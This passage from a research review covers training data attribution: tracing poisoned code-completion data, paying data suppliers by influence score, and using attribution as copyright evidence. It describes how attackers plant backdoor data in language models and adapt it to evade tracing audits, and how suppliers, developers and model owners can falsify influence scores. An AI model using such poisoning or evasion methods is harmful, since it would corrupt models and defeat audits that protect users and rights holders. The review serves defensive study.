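All of these methods need the training data. GAS and TracIn also need checkpoints saved during training, while Δ-Influence and RepT need only the final model. A developer can plan for this by keeping the checkpoints, but an outside auditor depends on the level of access the developer grants.

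*Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeTracer, which traces a code-completion model's insecure suggestions to training files without using the model's gradients. A language model first describes what is unsafe about a suggestion. A search then finds the 500 training files with the most similar code, and the language model checks each one for the same flaw.

In the main tests, attackers planted 20 files (140 for one attack) among 80,000 clean ones. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the planted files, and after the ones it found were removed, the attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time. Each trace cost 33 cents. In one test it also flagged 40 clean files, which were only 0.05% of the clean files but about two thirds of all the files it flagged. Like other text-matching methods, CodeTracer can't show by itself that a file caused the failure, so that evidence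 comes from retraining.

### Attackers who expect an audit

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested GAS against two attacks adapted to evade it. Each reduced GAS's AUPRC by only about 7%, in the stronger case from 0.73 to 0.68. The stronger attack also succeeded less often than the original, 64% of the time instead of 78%, partly because it needed so much memory that the researchers had to use fewer poisoned images. Gao and colleagues likewise report that CodeTracer remained accurate against two attacks designed to evade it. These results are encouraging, but in both studies the defenders designed the attacks. The experiments on Δ-Influence and RepT used existing attacks that weren't built to evade them.

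An attacker might also exploit the audit itself, by planting data that gets the developer to remove too many clean examples or by filing a false report that casts suspicion on someone else's data. Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest setting a limit on removals and having a person investigate if it is exceeded. CodeTracer's tests assume honest reports, and Gao and colleagues recommend that a person check the reports first.

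### The scale of the evidence

None of these experiments traces poison through a full pretraining run. RepT's largest model had 70 billion parameters, but the search covered only a small fine-tuning set. Gao and colleagues report accurate tracing with eight million clean files, also in fine-tuning. Reddy and colleagues filtered data at large scale, saving time by ignoring curvature and by computing gradients for only the last four blocks of layers. Their data was also for fine-tuning, and they did not trace an attack.

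Retraining may be a bigger obstacle than scoring. A developer can repeat a fine-tuning job overnight, but can't easily repeat months of pretraining to test a suspicion. In the Δ-Influence experiments, continuing to train the model on the remaining data took less compute than retraining from scratch and worked about as well. Methods that try to erase the flagged examples directly did more damage, because many of those examples were clean. Nobody knows whether continued training would repair a large pretrained model.

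### The defender's advantage

The defender has the model that failed, its training data and the exact training recipe, so they can compute scores on the real model and check them by retraining. An attacker usually has to plan with a proxy model and can't know the order in which the victim will train on the data. The defender also has only one failure to explain, so they might have enough compute for MAGIC's more accurate scores, though none of these tracing studies tested MAGIC.

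Attribution gives defenders less of an advantage than it appears to, because attackers can use it too. Muhamed and colleagues, for example, used it to score candidate poisons. Hammoudeh and Lowd also warn that their method may miss an attack that needs only a handful of planted examples. A person could instead read every example in a small fine-tuning set, but not in a large one.

The attacker also moves first. They can test their poisoned data against published tracing methods before planting it, but the defender can't start tracing until someone notices a failure or a search turns up a suspicious input.

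## Payment by influence score, and who can falsify the scores

An auditor who wrongly deletes a clean example usually does little harm, but an error in a payment scheme takes money from one person and gives it to another. Suppliers gain from raising their own scores, and the company that pays them gains from lowering those scores.

### How a scheme would pay

Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Copyright*, propose a scheme of this kind for AI music. A company pools its income from subscriptions, advertising and licences, and credits each generated song with a part of the pool according to how often people play or license it. It then divides that part among the training works that influenced the song. The influence of a training work m on a generated song s is

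**I(m, s) = log P(s | trained on all works) − log P(s | trained on all works except m)**

where P is the probability that the model gives to the song. A positive score means that the model would have been less likely to produce the song without m. If the model writes music one note at a time, the score for a passage is the sum of the scores for its notes, so the scheme can pay for a short clip as well as a whole song.

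Leave-one-out retraining takes too much computation, so Deng, Jiang and colleagues estimated the scores with TRAK and LoGra, an influence-function method that also compresses gradients. They tested both on models trained on classical piano pieces and pop songs, and the scores correlated reasonably well with the results of retraining.

The scheme also needs a rule for turning scores into money. Suppose a generated song earns $1 and four training works have scores of 6, 3, 1 and −2. Paying in proportion to the positive scores gives the first three 60, 30 and 10 cents. A rule that pays the top two equally gives them 50 cents each and the third nothing. In economic simulations, Deng, Jiang and colleagues found that the choice of rule strongly affects how unequal musicians' incomes are.

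Researchers who study attacks on schemes that pay by influence score mostly assume a top-k rule, which pays the same amount for each of the k highest-scored examples. One reason to pay only for the top examples is that attribution methods measure small contributions less reliably than large ones.

A scheme that is cheaper to run could pay for works according to their similarity to the output, which is already considered in copyright disputes. Deng, Jiang and colleagues found that similarity identified the most influential works but agreed poorly with influence for the rest. Payment by similarity would therefore miss much of the music that shaped the output, regardless of how useful either measure is as legal evidence.

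### What the music industry has announced

Sweden already has a licence that includes payment by influence. STIM, a society that collects royalties for about 100,000 songwriters and publishers, announced in September 2025 that it had signed an agreement with Songfox, a Stockholm start-up that generates music (Desmarais, 2025). RouteNote describes the first phase as a pilot with a limited number of works.

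Under STIM's *License for AI services*, the AI company must hire an approved attribution provider to analyse the generated music and must send STIM the results. STIM's preferred provider is the start-up Sureel. STIM divides the payment for training equally among all the licensed works, and uses attribution only for the payment for generated music. Where attribution is unreliable, STIM bases that payment on how the AI service used the works in training.

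CISAC's *STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence* describes the attribution as neutral and says it makes revenues "auditable in real time". STIM is more cautious in its terms, where it calls attribution "a relatively new and untested method" and at first asks for monthly analyses, partly to evaluate the technology.

Sureel's neutrality has also become less certain. In June 2026, Warner Music Group (2026) announced an agreement to buy Sureel. Warner says Sureel will remain a standalone platform, according to RTTNews' *Warner Music Group to Buy Sureel AI*. But as Sureel's owner, Warner would have a financial interest in the scores in any scheme that includes its catalogue.

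Canada is at an earlier stage. In July 2026 SOCAN (2026), the country's music rights society, named Musical AI an approved technology partner for attribution. The two will explore how to use the technology, but the announcement does not start payments or give accuracy figures. At a SOCAN event in 2024, Musical AI said it could determine by percentage which songs most influenced a generated piece, SOCAN Magazine reported. A percentage is a much stronger claim than a ranking, because the sizes of the scores have to be right as well as their order.

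Other companies avoid the problem by not paying by influence score. According to Water & Music's *How music AI attribution actually works*, LANDR, SourceAudio and Lemonaide split the money by each supplier's share of the dataset, while Musical AI, Sureel and Soundverse promise to track influence within the model. SourceAudio's president, Drew Silverstein, calls attribution "flawed in AI" in an IEEE Spectrum passage reproduced in Jaybird's *How Musicians Can Get Paid for Training AI*. He prefers a negotiated price for training.

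A product sold as attribution may not measure influence. Sureel has described an "integrated" option, for which the developer hands over the weights, gradients and losses from the whole training history, and a "decoupled" option that needs much less. *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning* (2025) describes how Sony's researchers measured influence in a model trained on 115,000 tracks by making it unlearn pieces of music and recording what else changed. But Complete Music Update (2026) reports that when a developer doesn't cooperate, Sony's technology compares the generated music with existing music. This is similarity matching, and a songwriter who receives only a percentage can't tell whether it came from similarity matching or a measurement of influence.

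### Music that influences everything

Even when a company measures influence, the scores need interpreting before they can be used to set payments. Earlier studies found that a few training examples rank as most influential for almost every output. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, looked for the same pattern in music. They fine-tuned four models on 30,000 ten-second segments, generated 480 clips with each, and computed scores with six attribution methods. In every case, part of the score was common to all the clips. A scheme that used the raw scores would keep paying the owners of the same few segments, whatever people generated.

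They separate this common part by subtracting each segment's average score. Suppose segment A scores 6, 5 and 7 on three clips, and segment B scores 5, 0 and 0. On the first clip, A ranks above B. But A's average is 6 and B's is about 1.7, so after subtraction A scores 0 on that clip and B scores 3.3. The model as a whole depends more on A, while the first clip depends especially on B. (The full method first puts the clips' scores on the same scale, and also separates a part shared by groups of clips.)

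Someone still has to decide which kind of dependence deserves payment. A training example that scores highly across many outputs might earn a regular income because the model needs it for all of them. It might also score highly only because the model predicts it badly. Researchers attribute the part of the score that is common across outputs largely to outliers and poorly learned examples, which have large gradients, and a supplier can produce such examples on purpose.

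### A supplier who alters its data

In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) consider a developer who regularly retrains a model, keeping most of the old data and buying some new data each time. In three of their experiments, the first model trains on 10,000 images, then honest suppliers add 900 and a dishonest one adds 100. The dishonest supplier can't see the training data, the weights or anyone's scores. It may make only small changes to real examples, because a developer could easily spot crude fakes.

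The developer pays the 100 highest-scored training examples for each test output. The supplier's share of the money is

**share = top-k places held by the supplier's examples / (k × number of test outputs)**

A supplier with ordinary data and 1% of the examples can expect about 1% of the money.

A supplier can increase its payment by turning its examples into outliers. Examples that the model has learned well get low scores, because their gradients are proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. If small changes to an image reduce p from 0.99 to 0.5, its score can grow about fiftyfold. The supplier keeps the correct labels, because mislabelled data tends to harm the model and get a negative score. It can find changes that lower p just by querying the first model.

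This reasoning has a gap, because the supplier adjusts the data to the first model but the developer computes the scores on the second, which has trained on the altered examples and may have learned them. Wang, Deng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, changing k of n training examples makes every influence score differ between the two models by an amount of order k/n. When k is small relative to n, an altered example with a high score on the first model should therefore keep most of it, and the scores of unaltered examples should stay about the same.

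The theorem assumes that training minimises a smooth loss and that the gradients, curvature and scores stay within fixed bounds. It gives the order of the change but not its size, and 1,000 new examples out of 11,000 is not a tiny fraction. Deep networks can memorise unusual examples, which then have almost no gradient, as happened with the planted images that Hammoudeh and Lowd studied. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the attack works on a deep network.

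The table turns the five experiments into payments from a pool of $1 million.

| Model and data | Attribution method | Payment for original data | Payment for altered data | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, handwritten digits | Influence functions | $9,800 | $63,100 | 644% |
| Small network, digits | Shapley value | $11,200 | $21,800 | 195% |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | TRAK | $11,200 | $66,800 | 596% |
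| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 photographs | TRAK | $9,500 | $17,600 | 185% |
| NanoGPT, Shakespeare | TRAK | $3,500 | $9,200 | 263% |

In the first row, the supplier's share rises from 0.98% to 6.31%. The extra $53,300 comes from the honest suppliers, who together lose 5.4% of their income. This is a large gain for one supplier, but each honest supplier might attribute a 5.4% loss to chance.

The gain was smallest for ResNet-18, the deepest of the image networks, and random noise could produce part of it. Noise of the same size as the careful changes increased the ResNet-18 payment from $9,500 to $12,500, but had almost no effect on the two handwritten-digit models. For ResNet-18, the careful changes earned about 40% more than the random ones.

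A second attack needs no access to the developer's model. The supplier trains imitations of the model on similar data, then alters its own examples to get high influence scores on the imitations. This raised payments to between 217% and 456% of the original on the image tasks. For ResNet-18, payments still reached 206% of the original when the imitations had a different design from the developer's model.

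The models in these experiments are small, and the developers don't screen for outliers. Screening could also exclude an honest supplier's most original work, which may be an outlier too. The experiments measure payments but don't test whether the altered examples really influence the model more. If they do, the scores are accurate, and the problem is paying for influence without checking whether it is useful.

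### A participant in shared training

Suppliers sometimes keep their data to themselves and train a model together through federated learning, as a group of hospitals might do with patient records. A server sends out the current model, each participant trains it on private data and returns the changes to the parameters, and the server averages those changes. Because participants send parameter changes instead of examples, they have more freedom to shape what the server scores.

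Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, tested this with ten participants who each had images from only some of the classes. The server scored them with a form of the Shapley value, which depends on how much each update improves the model:

**gain = U(w + g) − U(w)**

Here w is the current model, g is the update and U is a measure such as test accuracy. The dishonest participant adds a few artificial images from classes it lacks, chosen so that its update points in the direction the whole model has been moving.

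The researchers ran the attack on nine combinations of dataset and network, using the participant that ranked last without it. That participant rose to between second and seventh place, and its share of the credit reached 7% to 17%, compared with 10% for an equal split. In most combinations its original share was zero only because the researchers subtract the lowest score before calculating shares, so the change in rank is better evidence than the change in share.

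Participants that already ranked near the top gained little. A standard defence that discards unusual updates caught the dishonest participant less often than random guessing would have.

Gao, Hui and colleagues conclude that a participant can inflate its score without making the model worse, but their accuracy figures are mixed. Accuracy fell by two to four points in five of the nine combinations, changed by less than a point in two, and rose by two and seven points in the other two. Where it rose, the participant may have earned some of the credit, because its artificial images filled gaps in the data. A score based on usefulness should reward that, even if a contract for real patient records should not.

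Gao, Hui and colleagues adapted both of the earlier attacks on suppliers' individual examples, but these raised the last-ranked participant only to sixth and eighth place, while the team's own attack raised it to fourth. Averaging the updates probably dilutes the effect of a few unusual examples.

### A developer who follows the rules

The developer has more control over the model than any supplier does. Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026), in *FU-AUTHOR*, argue that payment by attribution is incentive-incompatible, meaning it rewards people for acting against its purpose. The full title makes this claim "for LLMs" in general.

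In their setting, some of the training data costs the developer nothing, such as books out of copyright, and the rest belongs to authors who are owed money. Both kinds compete for the same top-k places, and the developer keeps the money for every place that free data takes. It wants to maximise

**value of what the model learned from the authors − payments to the authors**

Like the outlier attack, the argument depends on a weakness of influence scores, which are low for well-learned examples. A developer who trains longer on the authors' books may therefore owe them less. If the developer also makes the model partly unlearn the free books, the gradients for those books grow, and those books take up more of the paid places.

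Keating and colleagues give the authors' side several advantages. An independent attributor has the true training data and the model that produced the text. The developer doesn't know which method the attributor uses, never sees a score, and uses only ordinary techniques that it could justify on other grounds.

The argument was tested on NanoGPT, a model with 11 million parameters that writes one character at a time, trained on 20 old books. Each of the five trials treated 15 books as the authors' and five as free. The attributor scored 1,000 points in the generated text and paid for the top 1,000 training examples for each point.

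| Further training | Next-character accuracy on authors' books | Text matched to the right book | Authors' share of $1 (TRAK) | Authors' share of $1 (LoGra) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1% | 67.4% | $0.72 | $0.72 |
| On authors' books | 60.5% | 82.4% | $0.65 | $0.67 |
| Also weak unlearning of free books | 58.0% | 79.2% | $0.47 | $0.61 |
| Also stronger unlearning | 48.4% | 82.1% | $0.26 | $0.60 |

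The payments fell, as predicted. A separate example used a model trained only on the scripts of *Star Wars* and *Romeo and Juliet*. After the attack, the model still wrote about Luke and the Death Star, but George Lucas's payment, calculated with TRAK, fell from 45 cents to 10.

The evidence that the developer keeps the value of the books is weaker. In the matching test, a language model picks which of the 20 books a passage sounds like, so the test measures style. The developer's model got worse at predicting unseen text from the authors' books in every version, by 20 points in the one that cut payments most. Keating and colleagues suspect overfitting, where a model memorises its training text and does worse on new text. A developer that damaged a commercial model this much would lose customers.

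The more of its income a developer owes to authors, the more it can save through the attack. Weak unlearning cuts payments by 36% under TRAK and 15% under LoGra, so a developer that owes authors 10% of its income would save 3.6% or 1.5% of that income. It profits only if the damage to the model costs less than it saves. The experiments don't measure that cost, so they establish a motive but don't show that a developer would profit.

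The claim in the title is also broader than the evidence. The paper contains no formal proof, and Keating and colleagues say they do not claim that every payment scheme based on attribution has this fault. They plan tests on models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. There appears to be no published reply yet.

A contract that owed authors a fixed percentage of the developer's income, and used the scores only to divide that sum among them, would remove much of the incentive, because moving credit to free books would save the developer nothing. The developer could still favour one author over another, for instance an author whose rights it owned. Scoring by the direction of gradients and not their length, as Hammoudeh and Lowd did to find planted images, might also weaken the attack. It isn't a complete remedy, because Han and colleagues included a method of that kind and still found a component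 common to all outputs.

### An owner who chooses the model

A less scrupulous owner could search for a model that gives the scores it wants. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) describes an owner that colludes with a supplier to raise the rank of that supplier's examples. The owner does not change the data and computes the influence scores correctly, but on a model it has trained to produce the higher rank.

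This is possible because models that classify equally well can have very different influence scores. Suppose a simple classifier gives the correct label a probability of 73% on one training example and 95% on another. The factor 1 − p is about 0.27 for the first and 0.05 for the second, a ratio of roughly six. If the owner doubles all the weights, every predicted label stays the same, but the probabilities become 88% and 99.8%, and the ratio rises to almost 50. This changes the examples' relative scores even before we count the change in curvature.

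To raise a particular example, the owner starts from the honest parameters θ and looks for parameters θ′ that minimise

**average score of the examples ranked above the target − score of the target**

while keeping the distance between θ and θ′ below a limit. The limit keeps the accuracy close to that of the honest model. A larger limit makes the attack succeed more often but does more damage to accuracy.

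Yadav and colleagues tried this on three photo datasets, training only the last layer of an otherwise fixed network. For each dataset, they picked 50 training images at random and tried to move each one to first place in the influence ranking.

| Dataset | Honest model's accuracy | Success with accuracy within 3 points | Best success rate | Accuracy lost at best rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.8% | 64% | 90% | 5.7 points |
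| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 92.2% | 88% | 94% | 5.4 points |
| Caltech-101 | 94.9% | 74% | 85% | 3.8 points |

The obvious alternative, giving the target image more weight in training, never moved it to first place. Keating and colleagues' argument may explain why. A model that trains more on an image learns it better, which reduces the image's gradient.

Yadav and colleagues also prove that the owner can't always succeed. For logistic regression and any chosen rank, some dataset contains an example that no model in the family can move to that rank. The proof shows only that such examples exist, so it doesn't protect any particular supplier. A more practical obstacle is that the owner optimises the scores for a known set of test images. When the researchers computed the scores on different images, the target often lost first place, though it was more likely to stay in a longer list of top examples.

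Falsified influence scores can also undermine efforts to make models fairer. Some developers use the scores to reweight training data so that the next model treats groups of people more equally. Yadav and colleagues manipulated the scores by multiplying the first model's weights by a constant, which left its predictions unchanged. In the model trained on the reweighted data, the gap between groups in how often they got a favourable decision was up to 16 percentage points larger than without the manipulation.

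This work covers only simple classifiers with at most about 200,000 trainable parameters. Computing how the scores respond to each change in the parameters was already difficult at that size, and the researchers leave large models to future work. Keating and colleagues' method is cruder, but it needs only ordinary training.

### Checking the scores

The simplest fraud is to invent the scores. An auditor who can submit test inputs has a good chance of catching it, because genuine scores follow a pattern. For a simple classifier with d parameters, every influence score is the dot product of two lists of d numbers, one for the training example and one for the test input. If the auditor requests scores for d + 1 test inputs, the scores for at least one input must therefore be a weighted sum of the scores for the others. Invented scores will almost never satisfy this. The auditor doesn't need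 the training data for this check, but scores computed correctly on a manipulated model will pass it.

Independent recomputation has the same limit. It is worth requiring because it catches false reports and coding mistakes. But in the supplier attack the developer computes the scores honestly, and Keating and colleagues assume an independent attributor from the start. In all of these cases, recomputing the scores from the same data and model would give the same wrong payments.

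To catch a manipulated model, an auditor has to check how the owner trained it. The owner could first publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the training data, code, settings and random seeds, which would no longer match if anyone changed them later. The auditor could then repeat the training and compare the results. The declared procedure shouldn't produce a specially chosen model like the one in Yadav and colleagues' attack. But small differences between machines can change the result of a long run, so the auditor would also need saved checkpoints to repeat short stretches.

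Yadav and colleagues suggest a proof of training instead. The model's owner uses a cryptographic technique called a zero-knowledge proof to show, without revealing the data or the weights, that a stated procedure produced the model. This would suit companies that won't show an auditor their training data. But producing the proof takes far more computing than the training itself, so it isn't yet practical for large language models.

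They also suggest checking whether the model is at a minimum of the training loss, as the influence formula assumes. A model that its owner has moved away from the minimum would fail this check. The check works for logistic regression, but language models rarely reach a minimum, so honest developers' models would fail too.

A training record or a proof would not stop the developer that Keating and colleagues describe, because that developer can declare every step of the extra training. The record would still help the attributor, who could compute scores at several checkpoints, including some from before the model had learned the authors' books so well. GAS found planted images in a similar way, but nobody has tested whether using several checkpoints would protect payments from falsified scores.

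Retraining tests come closest to checking what the scheme is supposed to pay for. The auditor removes an author's works, repeats the whole training procedure, including any later fine-tuning and unlearning, and measures how much worse the model becomes at producing the text in question. If the author's books still matter a great deal after the developer has lowered their scores, the test should show it. The test is too expensive and too noisy to run for every work. Han and colleagues removed 3,000 segments at a time, a tenth of their data. An auditor could similarly remove the catalogues of a few large suppliers, chosen at random after the developer has finalized the model, and compare the measured effects with the payments.

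Such a test would probably catch a supplier whose examples have high scores but no real effect. It wouldn't catch a supplier whose altered examples do change the model, or a participant whose artificial data improves it. In those cases, the buyer has to inspect the data and specify in the contract what it is buying. The buyer should also be careful about showing suppliers their scores, because that would help a dishonest supplier raise the scores of its next delivery.

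A payment scheme can also reduce how much money depends on the scores. STIM pays equally for each work used in training, so an outlier attack or a manipulated model can't change those payments. However, an influential song earns no more than one with no influence, and suppliers have a reason to register as many works as they can.

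## Copyright claims: what attribution can prove

Payment schemes assume that the developer has agreed to pay for training data. A copyright claimant usually has no such agreement and has to prove a case, while the developer holds most of the evidence.

Under US law, a copyright plaintiff must show that the defendant had access to the original work and that the new work is substantially similar to its protected expression. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) explains that access normally requires only a reasonable possibility that the defendant saw the work. But an AI developer can call any overlap a coincidence and insist on proof that the work was in the training data. Neither access nor substantial similarity requires proof of how much the work influenced the output.

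### Four facts and how to prove them

| What the claimant wants to show | Technique | Common sources of error |
|---|---|---|
| The work was in the training set | Corpus search, or membership inference from outside | Searching the wrong version of the data; mistaking good guesses for memory |
| The model copied the work and can reproduce it | Extraction | Prompts that supply the text; copies fetched from the web; output filters |
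| The output resembles the work | Side-by-side comparison | Stock phrases, shared sources, coincidence |
| The work influenced the output | Attribution | Inaccurate scores, duplicates, methods that disagree |

A corpus search is the most direct evidence. It can also prove copying, because a developer copies a work when it downloads the file for training. The search can miss a work if the developer cleaned or reformatted the text. A match in one dataset doesn't prove that the developer trained a particular model on it, so the claimant also needs the records that connect datasets to models.

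Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether a particular work was in its training set. In one test, researchers show the model a real passage from a book and three paraphrases, and the model has to pick the real one. Suppose it picks correctly 40 times out of 100. Random guessing would give about 25, with a standard deviation of 4.3, so 40 is strong evidence that the model isn't guessing. But a good model may pick an author's natural wording over a paraphrase even in a book it never trained on. If it gets 35 out of 100 on similar books published after its training ended, then 40 is only about one standard deviation above that baseline.

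In extraction, the claimant gives the model the opening of a work and checks whether the model continues it word for word. Long matches are hard to explain as chance. A model that had never trained on an article but guessed each next word correctly half the time would match 50 words in a row less than once in a quadrillion attempts.

The prompts matter because they may contain much of the text the model then repeats. In March 2026 OpenAI asked a judge to make the New York Times hand over the prompts behind an exhibit of copied articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). A chatbot may also copy an article it has just fetched from the web, and that output is evidence of copying but not of training on the article.

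Failure to extract a work proves little, since developers can block copied text before it reaches the user. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that, the same month, the judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs from before it installed such a filter.

### Why influence is not copying

Suppose a corpus holds 50 copies of a song, and the chance that the model reproduces the chorus on request is 1 − 0.9ᶜ, where c is the number of copies. With all 50, the chance is 99.5%. Removing one copy lowers it by less than 0.06 percentage points, so even a perfectly accurate leave-one-out score would be close to zero for every copy. Removing all 50 at once lowers the chance by 99.5 points, although their separate effects add up to only 2.9. The developer still copied the song 50 times, even if every copy's score is close to zero.

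Scoring all the copies as a group would fix the arithmetic, but someone has to decide what belongs in the group. The model can learn the same song from cover versions, live recordings and lyric websites, which may have different owners.

A work can also resemble an output without having helped to produce it. Suppose two songs share an opening, then the first rises to G and the second falls to E. Training on the second song makes E more likely after that opening and G less likely, so the second song has a negative influence on the model's reproduction of the first. Han and colleagues cite earlier work that found such cases in generated music. Influence doesn't require resemblance either. They cite evidence from image classifiers that the most influential training images for a test image may belong to a different class.

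Influence on a large commercial model is hard to prove. In *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025) checked their scores by retraining an image generator without the 500, 1,000 or 4,000 images they ranked highest. The generator had 100,000 training images, so even the smallest test removed 0.5% of the data, a far larger share than most claimants own. The team didn't repeat this check on Stable Diffusion, the image generator that artists and Getty Images have sued over, because retraining it many times would cost too much. For that model, they tested whether their fast method agreed with a slower attribution method, but a court couldn't determine from such agreement whether either method is right.

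### Inspecting OpenAI's data

Some claimants have been able to search a developer's private training data. In 2024, OpenAI agreed to let authors' lawyers and experts inspect its datasets at its San Francisco office, on a secured computer with no internet access. Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024) reports that visitors had to show identification and sign a log and a non-disclosure agreement. They could take notes but couldn't copy training data into them. A federal magistrate judge in California adopted the agreed rules, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024).

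The New York Times and other news publishers got a similar arrangement in their lawsuits, a controlled "sandbox" in a single room in San Francisco. OpenAI said at a September 2024 hearing that it had no tools to search the datasets efficiently, so the court left the searching to the publishers. The publishers, who file jointly as News Plaintiffs (2026), say that they had nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and that OpenAI refused to install some of their software and shut down running searches.

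In November 2024, the publishers told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased all their programs and search results from one of the machines. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says instead that a change the Times had requested wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive, that no data was lost, and that the Times only had to run its searches again. Either way, claimants who depend on the defendant's machines can lose weeks of work through someone else's mistake.

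The publishers now allege that OpenAI searched for their articles before directing them to the sandbox to do the same. In July 2026 they asked the court to sanction the company for hiding those searches, which they say they learned about when one of its witnesses testified again in April. The public version of their motion redacts most of the details, so outsiders can't judge the allegation. If it is true, the publishers spent months trying to repeat work that OpenAI had already done.

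Inspecting a corpus can show which articles it contains and how many copies of each. Computing gradient-based influence scores also requires the model's weights.

The parties also disputed ChatGPT's outputs. The publishers asked for 120 million logged conversations and got a sample of 20 million. OpenAI's expert found 24 word-for-word copies in the sample, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That is 1.2 per million, and if the sample were random, the true rate would probably be between 0.8 and 1.8 per million. But the publishers say OpenAI deleted billions of conversations and replaced about a tenth of the ones they had chosen. If so, the sample may be biased in ways that the margin of error doesn't cover.

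PPC Land contrasts those 24 copies with the publishers' figure of 10.8 million articles taken. Both numbers could be right, since OpenAI counted copies in the outputs and the publishers counted articles that OpenAI had copied. An accurate influence score could be tiny for nearly all of those articles and still be no defence against the claim that OpenAI took them.

### Searching an open corpus

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo models, so anyone can search it. The institute's OLMoTrace tool finds long runs of words in a model's reply that also occur in the training data, and shows the documents that contain them. It gives priority to the longest and most unusual runs, since nearly any reply contains stock phrases.

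The tool is fast because its index sorts every position in the corpus by the words that follow it. A search can then halve the remaining positions at each step, as a person does when looking up a word in a dictionary. Finding a phrase in a corpus of four trillion words takes about 42 steps.

OLMoTrace proves that particular words were in the training data and that the output repeats them. Like other text matching, it can't show that the model learned the words from the document it displays. It also misses paraphrases and borrowed plots. Its main limitation for claimants is that it only covers models with a public training corpus, and the developers they are suing generally keep their training data private.

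### What courts have decided

Courts in Munich and London disagree about whether a trained model contains copies of the works it learned from. In November 2025, the Munich regional court ruled for GEMA, Germany's music rights society, against OpenAI. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine songs in response to simple prompts, and the court concluded that the model itself contained copies of them.

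In July 2026, the same court ruled for GEMA again, against the music generator Suno, which must pay damages, as Rath (2026) reports in *Klage der Gema*. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court found infringement in the training, in the model, in offering the model to the public and in its outputs. The court compared the model to an MP3 file, which discards some of the sound but still contains the song. In both cases, the main evidence that the model held a copy was that people could get the work back out of it. Both are first-instance rulings.

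England's High Court took the opposite view in November 2025, when it held that Stable Diffusion does not store copies of Getty's photographs. Getty had dropped its claim about the training because it couldn't show that it took place in Britain. The court did find limited trademark infringement, because some generated images bore Getty's watermark. A watermark is good evidence that Getty's photographs influenced the model, but it doesn't show which ones. Getty's appeal was due before the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

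The EU's highest court may soon rule on liability for chatbot outputs. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that one of the court's advisers has suggested Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot gives infringing replies.

American cases have mostly depended on fair use, which allows some copying without permission, depending on its purpose and its effect on the market for the original. In 2025, judges in cases against Anthropic and Meta held that training was fair use, though in the Meta case partly because the authors had offered little evidence of harm to their market. The judge in the Anthropic case did not excuse the company's library of pirated books, and Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, as Mills (2026) notes in *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*. The settlement provided about $3,000 for each eligible book. Books qualified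 because they were on a list of pirated files, whether or not they had influenced the model.

Mukherjee and Chang describe two other cases in which the claimants could connect their work to the training data. The publisher Thomson Reuters could trace its legal summaries to a rival's research tool, and in 2025 a court rejected the rival's fair-use defence. Artists who sued Stability AI had used a public search site to find their images in the training data, and in 2023 a judge ruled that this was enough for a claim of direct infringement to proceed. That is a low bar, because the judge was deciding only whether the case could continue.

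The combined lawsuits against OpenAI in New York could settle more. In September 2026, the parties asked for a ruling without a trial. By 11 November, when Hendrix (2026) described the case in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, the judge had just accepted 56 briefs from outside groups but had not decided on fair use. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the US government supports fair use and the Wikimedia Foundation supports neither side. The foundation considers the training probably fair, but not ChatGPT's practice of fetching web pages and reproducing them. A judge who agreed would need to know whether a copied passage came from the model's weights or from a page ChatGPT had just fetched.

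*Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) argues that judges should assess a model by its outputs under realistic conditions. On that view, text that a claimant extracts with contrived prompts would carry little weight in a fair use decision. It would still be good evidence of what the model has memorised.

Evidence that news articles had little influence on OpenAI's models could help either side in the copyright case. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) reports the publishers' argument that OpenAI had no justification for taking their articles, because its own experts admit that the models didn't need news to learn general skills. Low influence would support that argument, but it would hurt the publishers if they asked for a share of profits in proportion to what their articles contributed.

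They need that second argument less if they can get statutory damages for every article, as they claim. US law normally sets these at $750 or more per work, so damages for 10.8 million articles would be at least $8.1 billion if every article qualified. A claimant who seeks the developer's profits instead can recover only those attributable to the infringement, and attribution scores might help divide the profits.

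An expert who brought influence scores to an American court would have to show that the method was reliable. Judges consider whether researchers have tested it, how often it is wrong and whether other experts accept it. Attribution does reasonably well on the first criterion and badly on the other two, because its accuracy varies widely from test to test and the methods often disagree. An expert could also take advantage of that disagreement by presenting only the most helpful result. To guard against this, the parties could agree on the method, the group of works and the cut-off before anyone computes a score, then check the result by retraining the model where they can afford it.

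An expert's funding can also matter. According to PayAuthors' *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report* (2026), the judge in the OpenAI case struck out an expert report for the authors in October 2026 and barred them from relying on a study of harm to the book market. OpenAI says it had pointed out that the authors' lawyers paid for the study without disclosing it.

### What developers must disclose

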